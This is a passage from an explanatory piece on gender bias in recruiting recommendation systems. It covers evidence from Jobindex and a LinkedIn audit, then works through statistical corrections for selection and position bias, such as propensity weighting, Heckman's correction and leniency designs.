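The study doesn't show exactly why fewer women reach the screen. Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that this is because all the recruiters use the same search engine. The jobs that employers bring to Jobindex may also matter, since the ratio counts everyone with a CV online, whatever their occupation. Suppose the database contains 2,000 women and 8,000 men in the building trades, and 8,000 women and 2,000 men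 in care work. If there are more building jobs, recruiters might contact 10% of the builders and 5% of the care workers, regardless of gender. They would contact 600 women and 900 men, a ratio of 0.67.

Kaya and Bogers partly accounted for the mix of jobs by calculating the ratio of contacts within each of 87 occupational categories. Women were over-represented in only 13. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians, 0.73 for childcare and 0.87 for nurses and midwives, but 1.39 for executives and 2.43 for medical secretaries. The mix of jobs therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the categories are broad, and software assigned them to the CVs, so a woman in the construction category might be looking for an office job.

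### Did the model inherit its gap from past recruiters?

Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model learned its bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs. The dates are consistent with this, since Jobindex hid those details in September 2021 and introduced the model in 2023. *An exploration of sentence pair classification* (2023), their earlier paper on the model, describes training on historical matches and mismatches between CVs and jobs. Neither paper gives dates for the training data, so we don't know how much of it came from before the change.

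This would be a case of inheritance, but the study didn't test it against other explanations. One reason to doubt it is that recruiters' manual searches produce a similar gap without names or photographs. The candidates recruiters viewed when they ignored the list had a ratio of 0.687, close to the 0.699 for the model's top candidates. The same factors, such as the wording of CVs or the mix of jobs, could keep women out of both the keyword results and the model's list.

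The model's labels also complicate the suggestion. They came from candidates' feedback, so bias reversal could have raised women's scores instead. The bias could still have entered if Jobindex used uncontacted people as negative examples, or if recruiters offered women less suitable jobs, which the women then turned down.

The later data give little support to another possibility, that the model correctly learned that women were less likely to be interested in the jobs. Jobs where recruiters contacted relatively more women had very slightly higher positive response rates (correlation 0.067). However, a comparison between jobs is only weak evidence about how women and men respond to the same job.

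Jobindex could test the suggestion by training one copy of the model on feedback from before September 2021 and another on later feedback, then running both on the same jobs and CVs. If names and photographs were the cause, the first copy should recommend fewer women than the second. Comparing both with a text-matching method not trained on feedback would show how much of the gap comes from the CVs and adverts.

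### The order of LinkedIn's search results

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) audited LinkedIn's rankings in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They collected results from Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of LinkedIn Recruiter, without telling the company. They ran 78 different searches between December 2024 and May 2025 and recorded about 26,000 candidates. Forty searches were for occupations, such as pharmacist or carpenter, in the New York area, and the other 38 were detailed queries based on real job adverts. The researchers inferred gender from first names, and these inferences matched their manual labels in 95% of 5,700 checks.

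They wanted to know, among other things, whether the results matched LinkedIn's account of its own system. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), LinkedIn's engineers reported that they reorder results to keep the gender mix near the top close to the mix among all matching candidates. Both teams measured the remaining difference with

skew = ln(group's share of the top k candidates / group's share of all matching candidates)

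If women make up 40% of the matching candidates but only 30 of the top 100, their skew is ln(0.30/0.40), or −0.29. MinSkew is the skew of the most underrepresented gender in a search. LinkedIn reported that reordering improved average MinSkew in the top 100 from −0.259 to −0.011, which is almost proportional representation.

Behzad and colleagues found much larger imbalances. The last column of the table shows what happened when they put the candidates in random order.

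| Top of the list | Average MinSkew | Women's skew, occupation searches | Women's skew, detailed searches | Women's skew, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | −0.253 | −0.144 | −0.105 |
| 50 | −0.278 | −0.111 | −0.095 | −0.089 |
| 75 | −0.247 | −0.109 | −0.093 | −0.100 |
| 100 | −0.213 | −0.104 | −0.090 | −0.072 |

A MinSkew of −0.360 means that the worse-off gender had about 70% of its expected share of the first 25 places. Chance alone can make MinSkew strongly negative, so this value doesn't show that the ranking favours men. Suppose women are 20% of the matching candidates, so they should get 5 of the first 25 places, but they get 3 in half the searches and 7 in the other half. MinSkew is −0.51 when they get 3 places and −0.11 when they get 7, which makes men the worse-off gender. Women get the right number of places on average, but the average MinSkew is −0.31.

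The MinSkew results are therefore good evidence that these lists were less tightly balanced than LinkedIn had reported, but they don't show clearly whom the imbalance hurts. Women's skew is more informative on that question. In the first 25 places of the occupation searches, it was clearly worse than in random order, while men's was slightly better. In the detailed searches the difference was smaller, and individual searches varied widely. From the second page on, women did about as well as they would have in random order. The audit is therefore evidence of a disadvantage for women mainly on the first page, where recruiters look most.

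Recruiter Lite hides the profiles of people more than three connections away from the recruiter. If LinkedIn balances the full list, hiding them could make the rest look unbalanced. The researchers therefore looked separately at 12 searches with almost no hidden profiles, and women were still often under-represented at the very top. The results for race were inconsistent, and the software that inferred race agreed with the researchers' labels only 72% of the time.

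The researchers also repeated many searches on five consecutive days to measure churn, the share of a group's members who drop out of the top k between two days. In the detailed searches, 45% of the women in the top 25 had dropped out a day later, compared with 38% of the men. Across all the later days, women's churn was higher than men's by 7.1 percentage points in the top 25 and 3.7 points in the top 50, with no significant difference in the top 75 or 100. A woman who drops out may be replaced by another woman, so higher churn doesn't necessarily reduce the number of women recruiters see. It might spread impressions, and therefore labels, over more women. But a recruiter who repeats a search a few days later is less likely to find the same woman again than the same man.

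An outside audit can't trace these differences to the training labels. Behzad and colleagues could see the order of the candidates but not the scores, InMails or replies behind it. The lists could look the same whether women ranked lower because recruiters used to contact them less, because fewer of them accepted InMails, or because the reordering didn't work as intended. Reordering can also hide a biased model, since a list may be balanced even when the scores are not. Skew also can't detect women the search missed, because it compares the top of the list only with the candidates the search returned. The Jobindex ratio accounts for these women by comparing selections with the whole database.

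For a more controlled test, the researchers tried to create fake profiles that differed in only one detail, but they ran into LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks. Such a test could show which details affect a candidate's rank, but not how the model came to rely on them.

### Has anyone observed amplification?

None of the studies reported here followed a hiring model through several retrainings, so amplification in hiring remains a prediction from theory and simulation. Jobindex never retrained its model during the study. Researchers auditing LinkedIn compared results over a few days, without knowing when the company updated its models, and the Swiss study measured recruiters' behaviour.

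The Jobindex data show that a simple comparison over time could be misleading. The ratio for the model's top candidates rose by 0.0021 a month, or roughly 0.05 over the study, although the model stayed the same. Kaya and Bogers think the mix of people in the CV database may have changed. If Jobindex had retrained the model every month, it would have been easy to credit retraining with the improvement.

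The ratio also rose among the people contacted by recruiters who used the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that these recruiters gradually learned the list's strengths and weaknesses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio rose on the model's list for the same jobs too, and recruiters had no influence over who was on it.

To measure amplification, a platform could keep a copy of its original model and run it alongside each retrained version on the same jobs and CVs. Changes in the database would affect both, so a growing difference between them would have to come from retraining, but it could still reflect a change in recruiters' own preferences. To isolate the effect of the rankings, the platform could train another version only on contacts that recruiters found without the model's help. Jobindex has 21,695 jobs where recruiters found contacts this way, though they differ from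 the jobs where recruiters chose to use the model's list.

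## Correcting for who was seen and who was contacted

Engineers can try to remove the influence of past rankings and past recruiters from the training data. A positive response enters the records only if a recruiter looks at a candidate and then contacts them. When a platform logs whole lists of search results, the chance that a recruiter looks depends heavily on the candidate's place in the list. For a candidate with recorded features x in place k,

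P(positive response | k, x) = P(examined | k) × P(contact | examined, x) × P(positive response | contact, x)

The examples so far have left out the first factor by assuming that recruiters look at everyone on the screen.

### Shuffling the top 100

LinkedIn dealt with the effect of position by randomizing the order of some search results. *From Query-By-Keyword to Query-By-Example* (Ha-Thuc, Yan and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of LinkedIn's talent search in which a recruiter names one to three ideal candidates instead of typing a query. To get training data for it, LinkedIn took a slice of traffic from its existing keyword search and shuffled the top 100 results before showing them. The shuffle ran for two full weeks, to cover both weekdays and weekends, and produced about 100,000 searches in which the recruiter sent at least two InMails. Ramanath and colleagues also trained and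 tested their rankers on shuffled results, collected from a slice of traffic over two months in 2017.

Recruiters don't look at all 100 candidates; on average, the last result they looked at or acted on was in 15th place. In an ordinary list, they would rarely reach a candidate in 80th place, so her label of 0 is weak evidence about her. In a shuffled list, she has the same 15% chance of landing in the first 15 places as the candidate the ranker put first. Many candidates still get a 0 because nobody looked at them, but now everyone is equally likely to be missed. If recruiters examine 15 of the 100, the all-impressions rates for groups A and B fall from 6% and 3% to 0.9% and 0.45%.

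The ratio between the groups is still two to one, because shuffling doesn't change whom recruiters choose to contact. The 2017 labels depended only on the recruiter, with an InMail earning the highest grade, a click a middle grade and a skipped result the lowest. The 2018 labels also depended on the candidate.

Shuffling also doesn't help people outside the top 100. LinkedIn's search cut more than 500 million members to a few thousand, and the old ranker then chose the 100. Extending the shuffle further down would help some of the people left out, but recruiters would see more unsuitable candidates. Shuffling fewer searches reduces the harm to recruiters but yields less data. When LinkedIn shuffled a small fraction of searches on the new product, it collected only a little over 2,500 searches in two weeks.

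### Separating attention from relevance

Because shuffling makes the results worse, engineers often prefer to correct for bias in their ordinary logs. Methods for doing this, mostly developed for web search, are called *unbiased learning to rank*. The bias can be large. According to *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), a document's position can affect its chance of a click more than its relevance does.

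*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) uses an examination model, in which a user clicks on a result if they examine it and find it relevant, and the chance of examination depends only on the result's position. Suppose recruiters examine every candidate in first place but only a quarter of those in tenth, and contact 20% of the bookkeepers they examine. The logged contact rates will be 20% in first place and 5% in tenth. To correct this, engineers weight each contact by 1 divided by the probability of examination at that position. A contact in tenth place then counts four times, and both rates come out at 20%.

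Joachims and colleagues proved that such weights give the right answer on average if every relevant result has some chance of being examined and that chance depends only on recorded information. Weights can't help candidates in 80th place if no recruiter scrolls that far. To estimate the examination probabilities, the researchers moved randomly chosen results to the top in a small pilot experiment, then used ordinary logs for the rest of the training. Their method substantially improved results on a working search engine. A platform with a shuffled slice could use it to estimate these probabilities too. Every place in a shuffled list holds a similar mix of candidates, so differences in contact rates between places must come from attention.

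Many later methods skip the experiment and estimate attention and relevance together. This can fail however much data the platform has. Suppose the old ranker always put bookkeepers first and accounts assistants second, and recruiters contacted 20% of the bookkeepers and 10% of the accounts assistants. The logs would be the same whether recruiters looked at both places equally often but preferred bookkeepers, or liked both groups equally but looked at second place half as often.

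*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that relative relevance can be recovered from the logs if and only if all the positions are connected in one network. Two positions are linked if results with the same features have appeared in both. In a simulation with two separate networks, three standard methods predicted clicks almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates had average correlations of only 0.58 to 0.83 with the truth. Moving a single document to a position in the other network and collecting clicks on it there raised the correlations to between 0.98 and 1.

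Position is rarely the only thing that affects attention. A recruiter's attention may also depend on whether the candidate has a photograph or whether the recruiter is using a phone. Each combination of position and context needs its own point in the network, so the network easily splits into disconnected parts. In a real web-search dataset, Chen and colleagues found that 20,704 such combinations formed 2,900 separate networks.

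Two candidates rarely have identical features, but similar features can be enough to separate relevance from the effect of position. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show this for two-tower models, which are widely used in industry. One network scores the item's features, another scores its position, and the sum determines the predicted chance of a click. The two scores can be separated when similar items appear in different positions, provided that small differences in features don't cause large jumps in the relevance score. Adding features makes such items harder to find.

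Even with enough overlap, the old ranker can distort the estimates if it used information that the new model lacks. In one of the researchers' simulations, the old ranker used 136 features and the new model used only 100 of them. The new model misestimated how much attention each position received, and the error grew as the old ranker's lists became less random. A recruiting platform could have this problem if it stopped using a feature, such as how often a candidate had accepted messages, but kept training on lists that the feature had helped to sort. The researchers removed the additional error by weighting each record by the inverse of the probability that the old ranker would put that item in that position. This weighting didn't work when the old ranker always produced the same order.

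Luo, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a different explanation in *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking*. They argued that when a good ranker puts relevant results at the top, joint methods attribute too many of the clicks there to position and too few to relevance. They proposed training part of the model to reproduce the old ranker's scores, then holding that part fixed while estimating the effect of position. The 2025 paper argues that a two-tower model already accounts for both relevance and position, so a good old ranker shouldn't bias its estimates unless the model is wrong or the data lack overlap. It traces some of the reported failures to simulations in which the old ranker sorted by experts' judgements that the new model couldn't reproduce from its features. On either account, a platform that has improved its ranker can't assume that a correction that worked on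 the old logs will work on the new ones.

The best large test on real data gave discouraging results. Baidu, the Chinese search company, released records of 1.2 billion search sessions, and the dataset's creators found that four standard corrections did no better overall than ignoring position. Their experiments had problems, including models that scored worse than a random ordering, so *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with cleaner data and more methods. Several ways of estimating attention all indicated that users strongly favoured the top positions, so there was a real bias to correct. The corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks but didn't consistently improve the rankings as judged by experts. The choice of features and training objective mattered much more. A recruiting platform might likewise get better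 at predicting contacts without getting better at finding suitable people.

### Weighting by the contact propensity

Engineers can apply the same arithmetic to the recruiter's choice. Let e(x) be the contact propensity, and assume from here on that recruiters have examined everyone in the data. As before, C is 1 if the recruiter contacts a candidate, and Y is 1 if the candidate would respond positively to a contact. *Inverse propensity weighting* estimates the rate of interest among n candidates as

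(1/n) × the sum over all candidates of C × Y / e(x)

Someone nobody contacted adds zero, and someone who responded positively adds 1/e(x). For a candidate with features x, the average contribution is

e(x) × P(Y = 1 | x, C = 1) / e(x) = P(Y = 1 | x, C = 1)

The propensity cancels, and if outcomes are missing at random, the right-hand side equals P(Y = 1 | x), the rate that would result if recruiters contacted everyone.

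In the running example, recruiters contact 20% of group A and 10% of group B, so the weights are 5 and 10. Group A's 60 positive responses count as 300, and so do group B's 30. Each group has 1,000 people, so the estimated positive response rate is 30% for both.

The contacts-only label already gave 30% for both groups without weights. Weighting makes a difference when recruiters contact some kinds of people within a group more than others. In an earlier version of the example, half of group B had said on their profiles that they were ready to change jobs. Recruiters contacted 15% of them and got 30 positive responses, and contacted 5% of the others and got 5. The contacts-only rate is 35%. With weights, the 30 responses count as 200 and the 5 as 100, which gives the correct 30%.

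A flexible model that takes readiness as an input doesn't need the weights, because it learns the right rate for each kind of person. But engineers may use a simpler model, or keep a feature out of the ranker for legal reasons while still using it to estimate propensities. The model may then be able to fit some kinds of people better only by fitting others worse. If engineers divide each contacted candidate's penalty by e(x) during training, they get the best overall fit for everyone recruiters saw, instead of for those they contacted.

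The platform also has to estimate e(x), since it doesn't control whom recruiters contact. Errors in e(x) carry over directly to the estimate of interest. If the platform puts group B's propensity at 12% instead of 10%, its estimate of the group's interest falls to 25%.

### Rare contacts, clipping and the doubly robust estimator

Suppose a third group, C, also has 1,000 people, 30% of whom would respond positively, but recruiters contact only 1% of them. The platform can expect about 10 contacts and 3 positive responses, each with a weight of 100. One more or one fewer positive response changes the estimate by 10 percentage points. There is a 5% chance that nobody responds positively, which gives an estimate of zero, and an 8% chance that six or more people do, which gives an estimate of 60% or higher. The standard error is 17 points, compared with 5 for group B and 4 for group A.

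Engineers often limit this variation by capping the weights, which is called *clipping*. With a cap of 20, groups A and B are unaffected and group C's standard error falls to 3.5 points. But group C's three expected responses now count as 60, so its estimate falls to 6%. A cap of 1 would reproduce the all-impressions label, with 0.3% for group C. Clipping therefore brings back the penalty for the people whom recruiters contact least.

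The harm is smaller if engineers apply the capped weights to a penalty calculated only on contacted people, because the cap limits the weights on refusals as well as acceptances. Group C's score doesn't automatically fall, but the group has less influence on the model, so the model will score its members more like everyone else.

The *doubly robust estimator* adds a second source of information. Let m(x) be a model's prediction of the response rate for people with features x. The estimate is

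(1/n) × the sum over all candidates of [m(x) + C × (Y − m(x)) / e(x)]

A doubly robust estimator starts with the model's predictions for everyone, then uses the responses of the people contacted to correct the total. Suppose group B has 1,000 people and the model wrongly predicts that 25% would respond positively, for a starting total of 250. Among the 100 people contacted, the model predicted 25 positive responses, but there were 30. Each contacted person has a weight of 10, so the 5 extra responses add 50, which brings the estimate to 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

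The estimator is called doubly robust because only one of its two models has to be right. If m(x) is correctly 30%, the errors among contacted people average to zero, so wrong propensities don't bias the estimate. If both models are wrong, the estimate is usually wrong too, though perhaps not by much. With a prediction of 25% and a propensity of 12.5%, group B's estimate is 29% rather than 30%.

Double robustness lowers group C's standard error only from 17 points to 14.5, even with a perfect prediction of the group's 30% rate, because whether a particular person says yes is still mostly unpredictable. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that very low propensities are likely when people decide by thresholds. For example, a recruiter who insists on a particular certificate will contact almost nobody without it.

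### Modelling the whole funnel

Online shops have a similar selection problem, because they learn whether a customer will buy an item only after a click. In *Entire Space Multi-Task Model* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), researchers at Alibaba proposed learning both steps from all impressions. In recruiting terms, one network estimates the probability of contact, c(x), and another the probability of a positive response after contact, r(x). Training minimizes the sum over all impressions of

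L(C, c(x)) + L(C × Y, c(x) × r(x))

where L is the cross-entropy penalty. The first term compares the contact network with what recruiters did. The second compares the product of the two outputs with the all-impressions label. Nothing trains r(x) directly. In the running example, c(x) settles at 20% and 10% and the products at 6% and 3%, so r(x) has to be 30% for both groups.

Dividing the predictions of two separate models would give the same answer in principle, but it is unstable when contacts are rare and can produce probabilities above 1. The networks in the joint model also share the part that turns features such as job titles into numbers, so impressions that led to no contact can still help the response network learn what an unusual job title resembles.

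Ma and colleagues tested the model on 84 million impressions from the shopping site Taobao, which led to 3.4 million clicks and 18,000 purchases. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than chance. At predicting which clicks led to purchases, the joint model reached 68.6%, and a model trained only on clicked items reached 66.0%. A model that also treated randomly chosen unclicked items as negatives, much as Randstad's did with random résumés, reached 65.2%. On the full dataset of 8.9 billion impressions, the joint model beat the clicks-only model by 2.2 points.

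Ma and colleagues say that their model eliminates sample selection bias, which is true only in a limited sense. The response network's target is the product divided by the probability of contact, which is P(Y = 1 | x, C = 1), the same rate that the contacts-only label estimates. That rate applies to uncontacted people only if outcomes are missing at random. Ma and colleagues' tests couldn't check that assumption, since there is no record of whether customers would have bought the items they didn't click on.

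If the contact network puts group B's propensity at 12% and the product of the contact and response rates is correctly 3%, the response network will learn a response rate of 25%. *Entire Space Counterfactual Learning for Reliable Content Recommendations* (2022) examines whether the 2018 model gives biased estimates of purchases after a click, and whether it wrongly treats clicking and buying as independent. Its alternative keeps both original penalties and adds a third that trains the response network directly, using either inverse propensity weights or a doubly robust correction. In the new penalty, the contact network's output serves as the propensity, but training treats it as a fixed number. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by exaggerating how often recruiters contact people, which would shrink the weights.

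*On Predicting Post-Click Conversion Rate via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) goes further by generating labels for unclicked items to represent what the customer would have done after clicking. These labels let the response network train on people outside the selected group. Because the labels are generated rather than observed, their accuracy depends on the causal model that produces them.

A joint model is useful in recruiting mainly because it keeps the recruiter's judgement and the candidate's interest separate. Engineers can rank by c(x)^a × r(x), where a is the weight they give to the recruiter's judgement. This reproduces the all-impressions label when a is 1 and the contacts-only label when a is 0.

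No value of a works for every case. In the earlier example of a bookkeeping job, recruiters contacted 20% of the bookkeepers and 1% of the shop managers, with response rates of 15% and 60%. Bookkeepers rank first only if a is above about 0.46. But at a = 0.5, group A scores 1.4 times as high as group B, though the groups are equally interested. If recruiters were wrong to neglect group B and right to neglect shop managers, the platform would need a different value of a for each case, and its records don't show which groups recruiters were wrong to neglect.

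### Inferring the missing labels

Another approach is to estimate the missing labels. Chang and Wiens developed their method for medicine, where patients who were never tested are often recorded as healthy. Doctors may test some groups less than others with the same symptoms, so a model trained on these records will underestimate illness in the less-tested groups. The all-impressions label has the same flaw because it records candidates whom recruiters never contacted as negatives.

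Their method is a version of *expectation-maximization*, a standard technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model. Applied to recruiting, it works as follows:

1. Train one model to predict contact from a candidate's features and group, and another to predict positive responses using only contacted people. Call their predictions t and p.
2. Give every contacted candidate their actual response as a label, q. For everyone else, set q to the current prediction p, so an uncontacted candidate might have the label 0.3.
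3. Retrain the response model on everyone, minimizing L(q, p) + q × L(C × Y, p × t).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions stop changing.

The first penalty in step 3 keeps predictions close to the labels. The second penalizes predictions that don't fit the original records, in which uncontacted people have a 0. It pushes p down for an uncontacted person, more so when contact was likely. Where recruiters contact almost nobody, a missing response is weak evidence, so this penalty hardly changes the prediction.

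In the running example, the method settles at scores of 39.8% for group A and 39.4% for group B. Both are too high, mainly because the two penalties together count each positive response twice. Chang and Wiens designed the method to rank people correctly, so the error matters less than it would in a method meant to estimate probabilities. The two groups' scores are almost equal, as they should be.

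The method assumes that, among candidates whose other features are the same, a candidate's group affects whether recruiters contact them but not whether they are interested. It also assumes that contacting a candidate reveals whether they are interested. A medical test usually does reveal whether a patient has the disease, but most contacts at Jobindex got no reply.

Chang and Wiens tested the method on simulated data and hospital records, but not on hiring. In their main simulation, doctors were twice as likely to test one group, although illness was half as common in it. The method had a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 when untested people counted as healthy. Training only on tested people scored higher, at 0.815, but fell as low as 0.623 across different versions of the simulation, while the new method never fell below 0.768. The new method's accuracy also differed less between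 the two groups.

These advantages in fairness appeared only when the number of people doctors tested was between about a third and twice the number who were ill. With fewer tests, every method left large differences between groups, and with more, training on tested people alone was enough. Jobindex recruiters contact about 22% of the people they view, and 15% of those contacted respond positively. If the people they view but don't contact would respond at the same rate, there are about 1.5 contacts for each interested person, which is within the favourable range.

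The hospital experiment involved predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in 5,301 patients. Doctors had tested about 90% of them, so Chang and Wiens could hide some results and compare predictions with what had happened. The method's median AUC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the complete labels. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller differences between Black and white patients, though one of these predicted much worse than chance.

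### Hidden information and missing overlap

All these corrections for contact assume that recorded features explain whom recruiters chose. The fourth column of the table shows what happens when they don't. Recruiters contact only the people in group B who are ready to move, and the platform doesn't record readiness. The true rate of interest is 30% in groups A and B throughout.

| Method | Group A | Group B, contacted without regard to readiness | Group B, only ready people contacted | People recruiters never contact |
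|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 30% | 30% | 40% | No estimate, because the weight is 1/0 |
| Doubly robust estimator | 30% | 30% | 40% | No valid correction to a prediction based on other people |
| Entire-space model | 30% | 30% | 40% | Any response rate fits the data |
| Expectation-maximization | 40% | 39% | 49% | The initial prediction, based on other people |

With hidden information, all four methods put group B well above group A. They agree because they make the same assumption, so their agreement doesn't confirm the result. The shop managers are an extreme case. The 10 whom recruiters contacted used to do their shops' accounts, and weighting turns their six positive responses into 600 out of 1,000. Selection models and methods that compare stricter and more lenient recruiters can allow for some hidden information, but they need assumptions of their own.

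Missing overlap is less obvious in a ranker's output, because most of these methods still score people no recruiter has ever contacted, such as the long-unemployed bookkeepers.

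## Correcting when recruiters knew more than the data show

When recruiters contacted only people who were ready to change jobs, weighting gave an estimate of 40% for group B's rate of interest, instead of the true 30%. The platform had no record of readiness, so it estimated a contact propensity of 10% for everyone in the group. The true propensity was 20% for the 500 people who were ready and zero for the other 500.

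*PUID* (Li, 2026), a paper on recommender systems, distinguishes the nominal propensity, which depends only on recorded features, from the true propensity, which also depends on hidden information. When hidden information matters, inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator are biased even if a platform estimates the nominal propensity perfectly. If recruiters contact 15% of the ready people and 5% of the others, as in an earlier example, the correct weights are 6.7 and 20, but a platform that doesn't know who is ready gives everyone a weight of 10 and estimates 35%. When recruiters contact only ready people, even the correct weights fail, because the data contain no responses from anyone else.

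### Heckman's correction

Economists have a similar problem with wages. They may want to know how education affects pay, but they have wages only for people with jobs, who may differ from everyone else in ways the data don't show. In 1979, the economist James Heckman published a correction that describes selection and outcome with two linked equations. Applied to recruiting, they are:

- selection: a recruiter contacts a candidate if θz + v > 0
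- outcome: the candidate's interest is αx + ε

Here x is the candidate's recorded features, and z contains the same features plus at least one variable that affects contact but not the response. The method estimates the coefficients θ and α. The terms v and ε stand for everything missing from the data that affects contact and interest, and the method assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution. If recruiters use hidden information to pick keen people, v and ε are positively correlated. The average interest of contacted candidates is then

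αx + σλ, where λ = φ(θz) / Φ(θz)

The correction term is σλ, where σ measures how closely the two hidden terms move together and λ = φ/Φ, the standard normal density divided by the cumulative normal probability (here, the contact propensity). The ratio λ is 1.40 when the propensity is 20%, 1.76 at 10% and 2.67 at 1%. It rises as contact becomes less likely because someone whom recruiters contacted despite a low propensity probably had something in their favour that the data don't show.

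Engineers first fit a model of whether recruiters contacted each candidate they saw, and use it to calculate λ. They then fit a model of contacted candidates' responses using both x and λ. In that second model, αx alone estimates the interest of everyone with those features, contacted or not.

Suppose recruiters contact 10% of group B in busy weeks, and 40% of those contacted respond positively. In quiet weeks they contact 20%, and 38% respond positively. λ is 0.355 lower in quiet weeks and the response rate is 0.02 lower, so σ is about 0.02 / 0.355 = 0.056. In busy weeks λ is 1.76, so the estimated positive response rate for the whole group is 0.40 − 0.056 × 1.76, or about 30%.

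The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the response rates. If the rate in quiet weeks were 39%, the estimate would be 35%. With 9,500 contacts in each kind of week, each response rate would have a standard error of only half a point, but the estimate for the whole group would still have a standard error of about 3 points.

The method also assumes a normal distribution, which doesn't fit the running example, where readiness is a yes-or-no fact. If recruiters contact only ready people, 40% respond positively in both busy and quiet weeks, so the method finds σ = 0 and leaves the estimate at 40%. The assumption matters even more if z contains nothing beyond x, because the method can then separate αx from σλ only by the curvature of λ, which is nearly straight over much of its range.

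*Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) adapts Heckman's correction to search results. The first step predicts whether the old ranker showed a result, and the second predicts whether the user clicked on it. The researchers tested the method on web-search data with experts' relevance judgements. They simulated users who saw only the first few results and were less likely to examine those in lower positions. When attention fell off slowly, the method ranked relevant results higher than propensity weighting did. When it fell off so steeply that users examined only about 3% of results in tenth place, propensity weighting did better on the smaller of two datasets but not on the larger.

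Heckman's correction also worked better than weighting when some clicks were mistaken. When 10% of clicks went to irrelevant results and users saw no more than 15 results, weighting did worse than no correction. Recruiters also sometimes contact unsuitable people, so Heckman's correction could have a practical advantage.

However, these experiments provide little evidence about whether the method corrects for hidden information. The simulated old ranker used the same features as the new one, so there was no hidden information to correct for. Ovaisi and colleagues also used every first-step variable in the second step too. They showed that the method can help with results users never saw, which is closer to the problem of missing overlap.

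### What changes contact but not the response?

Recruiters' workload might serve as the extra variable, since Jobindex recruiters spend less time on each job in busy periods. But they may be busy because many employers are hiring, in which case candidates also have other offers. A colleague's sick leave would be better, since it makes the remaining recruiters busier without changing the job market. Even then, a recruiter in a hurry may write a worse message, which could itself reduce replies.

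The contact target is another possibility. With about 106 people viewed per job at Jobindex, increasing the target from 15 to 25 would raise the average contact propensity from 14% to 24%. But the factors that determine the target, such as the industry, probably also affect candidates' interest. Jobindex could solve this by setting the target at random among similar jobs.

A platform can also use differences between recruiters. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, explain how researchers compare strict and lenient decision-makers, such as judges or patent examiners, who receive similar cases. The decision-maker is an *instrument*, something that changes the decision but affects the outcome only through that decision.

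Suppose a platform assigns bookkeeping jobs at random to two recruiters, who each see 1,000 people from group B. The strict recruiter contacts 100 of them and gets 40 positive responses. The lenient recruiter contacts 200 and gets 70. If the lenient recruiter contacts everyone the strict one would have contacted, plus another 100, the extra people respond positively at a rate of

(70 − 40) / (200 − 100) = 30%

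This rate is lower than either recruiter's overall rate, 40% or 35%, because both of those include the people who looked most promising to the strict recruiter. It can help a platform decide whether strict recruiters should contact more people. But it applies only to the extra 100, and neither recruiter's records show how the remaining 800 would have responded.

### Where the comparison can fail

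The comparison requires jobs to be assigned to recruiters at random, or nearly so. Jobindex recruiters take jobs from a queue. This would be random enough if they always took the next job, but not if they picked the jobs they knew best. The US patent office assigns applications to groups of specialists, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compare examiners within the same group and period. Jobindex could compare recruiters who handle the same industry in the same month. On LinkedIn, recruiters work for different employers, so one recruiter might have a higher response rate only because candidates prefer that employer.

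Both recruiters must also choose from similar people. Randomly assigning jobs doesn't guarantee this, because recruiters write their own searches. At Jobindex, a fairer comparison would count how many of the 100 people on the model's list each recruiter contacts, because the model produces that list before the recruiter does anything.

The formula also requires that the recruiters rank candidates in the same order and differ only in how far down they go. Suppose instead that the lenient recruiter skips 50 of the strict recruiter's choices, of whom 30 would have responded positively, and contacts 150 other people, of whom 60 do. The totals are still 200 contacts and 70 positive responses, so the formula still gives 30%, but 40% of the people contacted only by the lenient recruiter responded positively.

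Recruiters could easily disagree like this. One might value experience and another qualifications, or one might be better at judging candidates. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite research on radiologists in which differences in skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency. But they also cite a study of judges on the same panels, whose rankings often conflicted, though not enough to bias such estimates substantially. With many decision-makers, it's enough that those who would select a given person are more lenient, on average, than those who wouldn't. A platform could check how often its recruiters disagree by asking several of them to choose independently from the same list.

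Finally, the recruiter must affect the response only by deciding whether to make contact. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider this reasonable for patent examiners, unless the examiners also advise the firms. But recruiters also write the messages, and one who sends 200 may take less care over each than one who sends 100. If the lenient recruiter loses a tenth of their positive responses as a result, they get 63 instead of 70, and the formula gives 23% instead of 30%. The error is large because the formula attributes the seven responses lost across all 200 people to only the extra 100.

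Standard messages would reduce this problem, so software that writes every message, as LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant does, might make recruiters easier to compare, as long as recruiters still decide whom to contact. Standard wording would help less at a staffing agency, because a client may trust one consultant's recommendations more than another's.

If a platform has hundreds of recruiters who each handle few jobs, its estimates of their leniency are noisy and partly reflect the candidates whose responses it is analysing. This pulls the usual estimate, two-stage least squares, towards the uncorrected one. The share of the original bias that remains is roughly 1 divided by the expected F statistic, which measures how strongly recruiters' identities predict contact. With an F of 5, about a fifth of the bias remains. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend an estimator that leaves each case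 out when calculating the leniency of its decision-maker. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) applies the leniency approach to hiring by comparing lenient and strict recruiters who screened applicants for interviews.

### From the extra candidates to everyone

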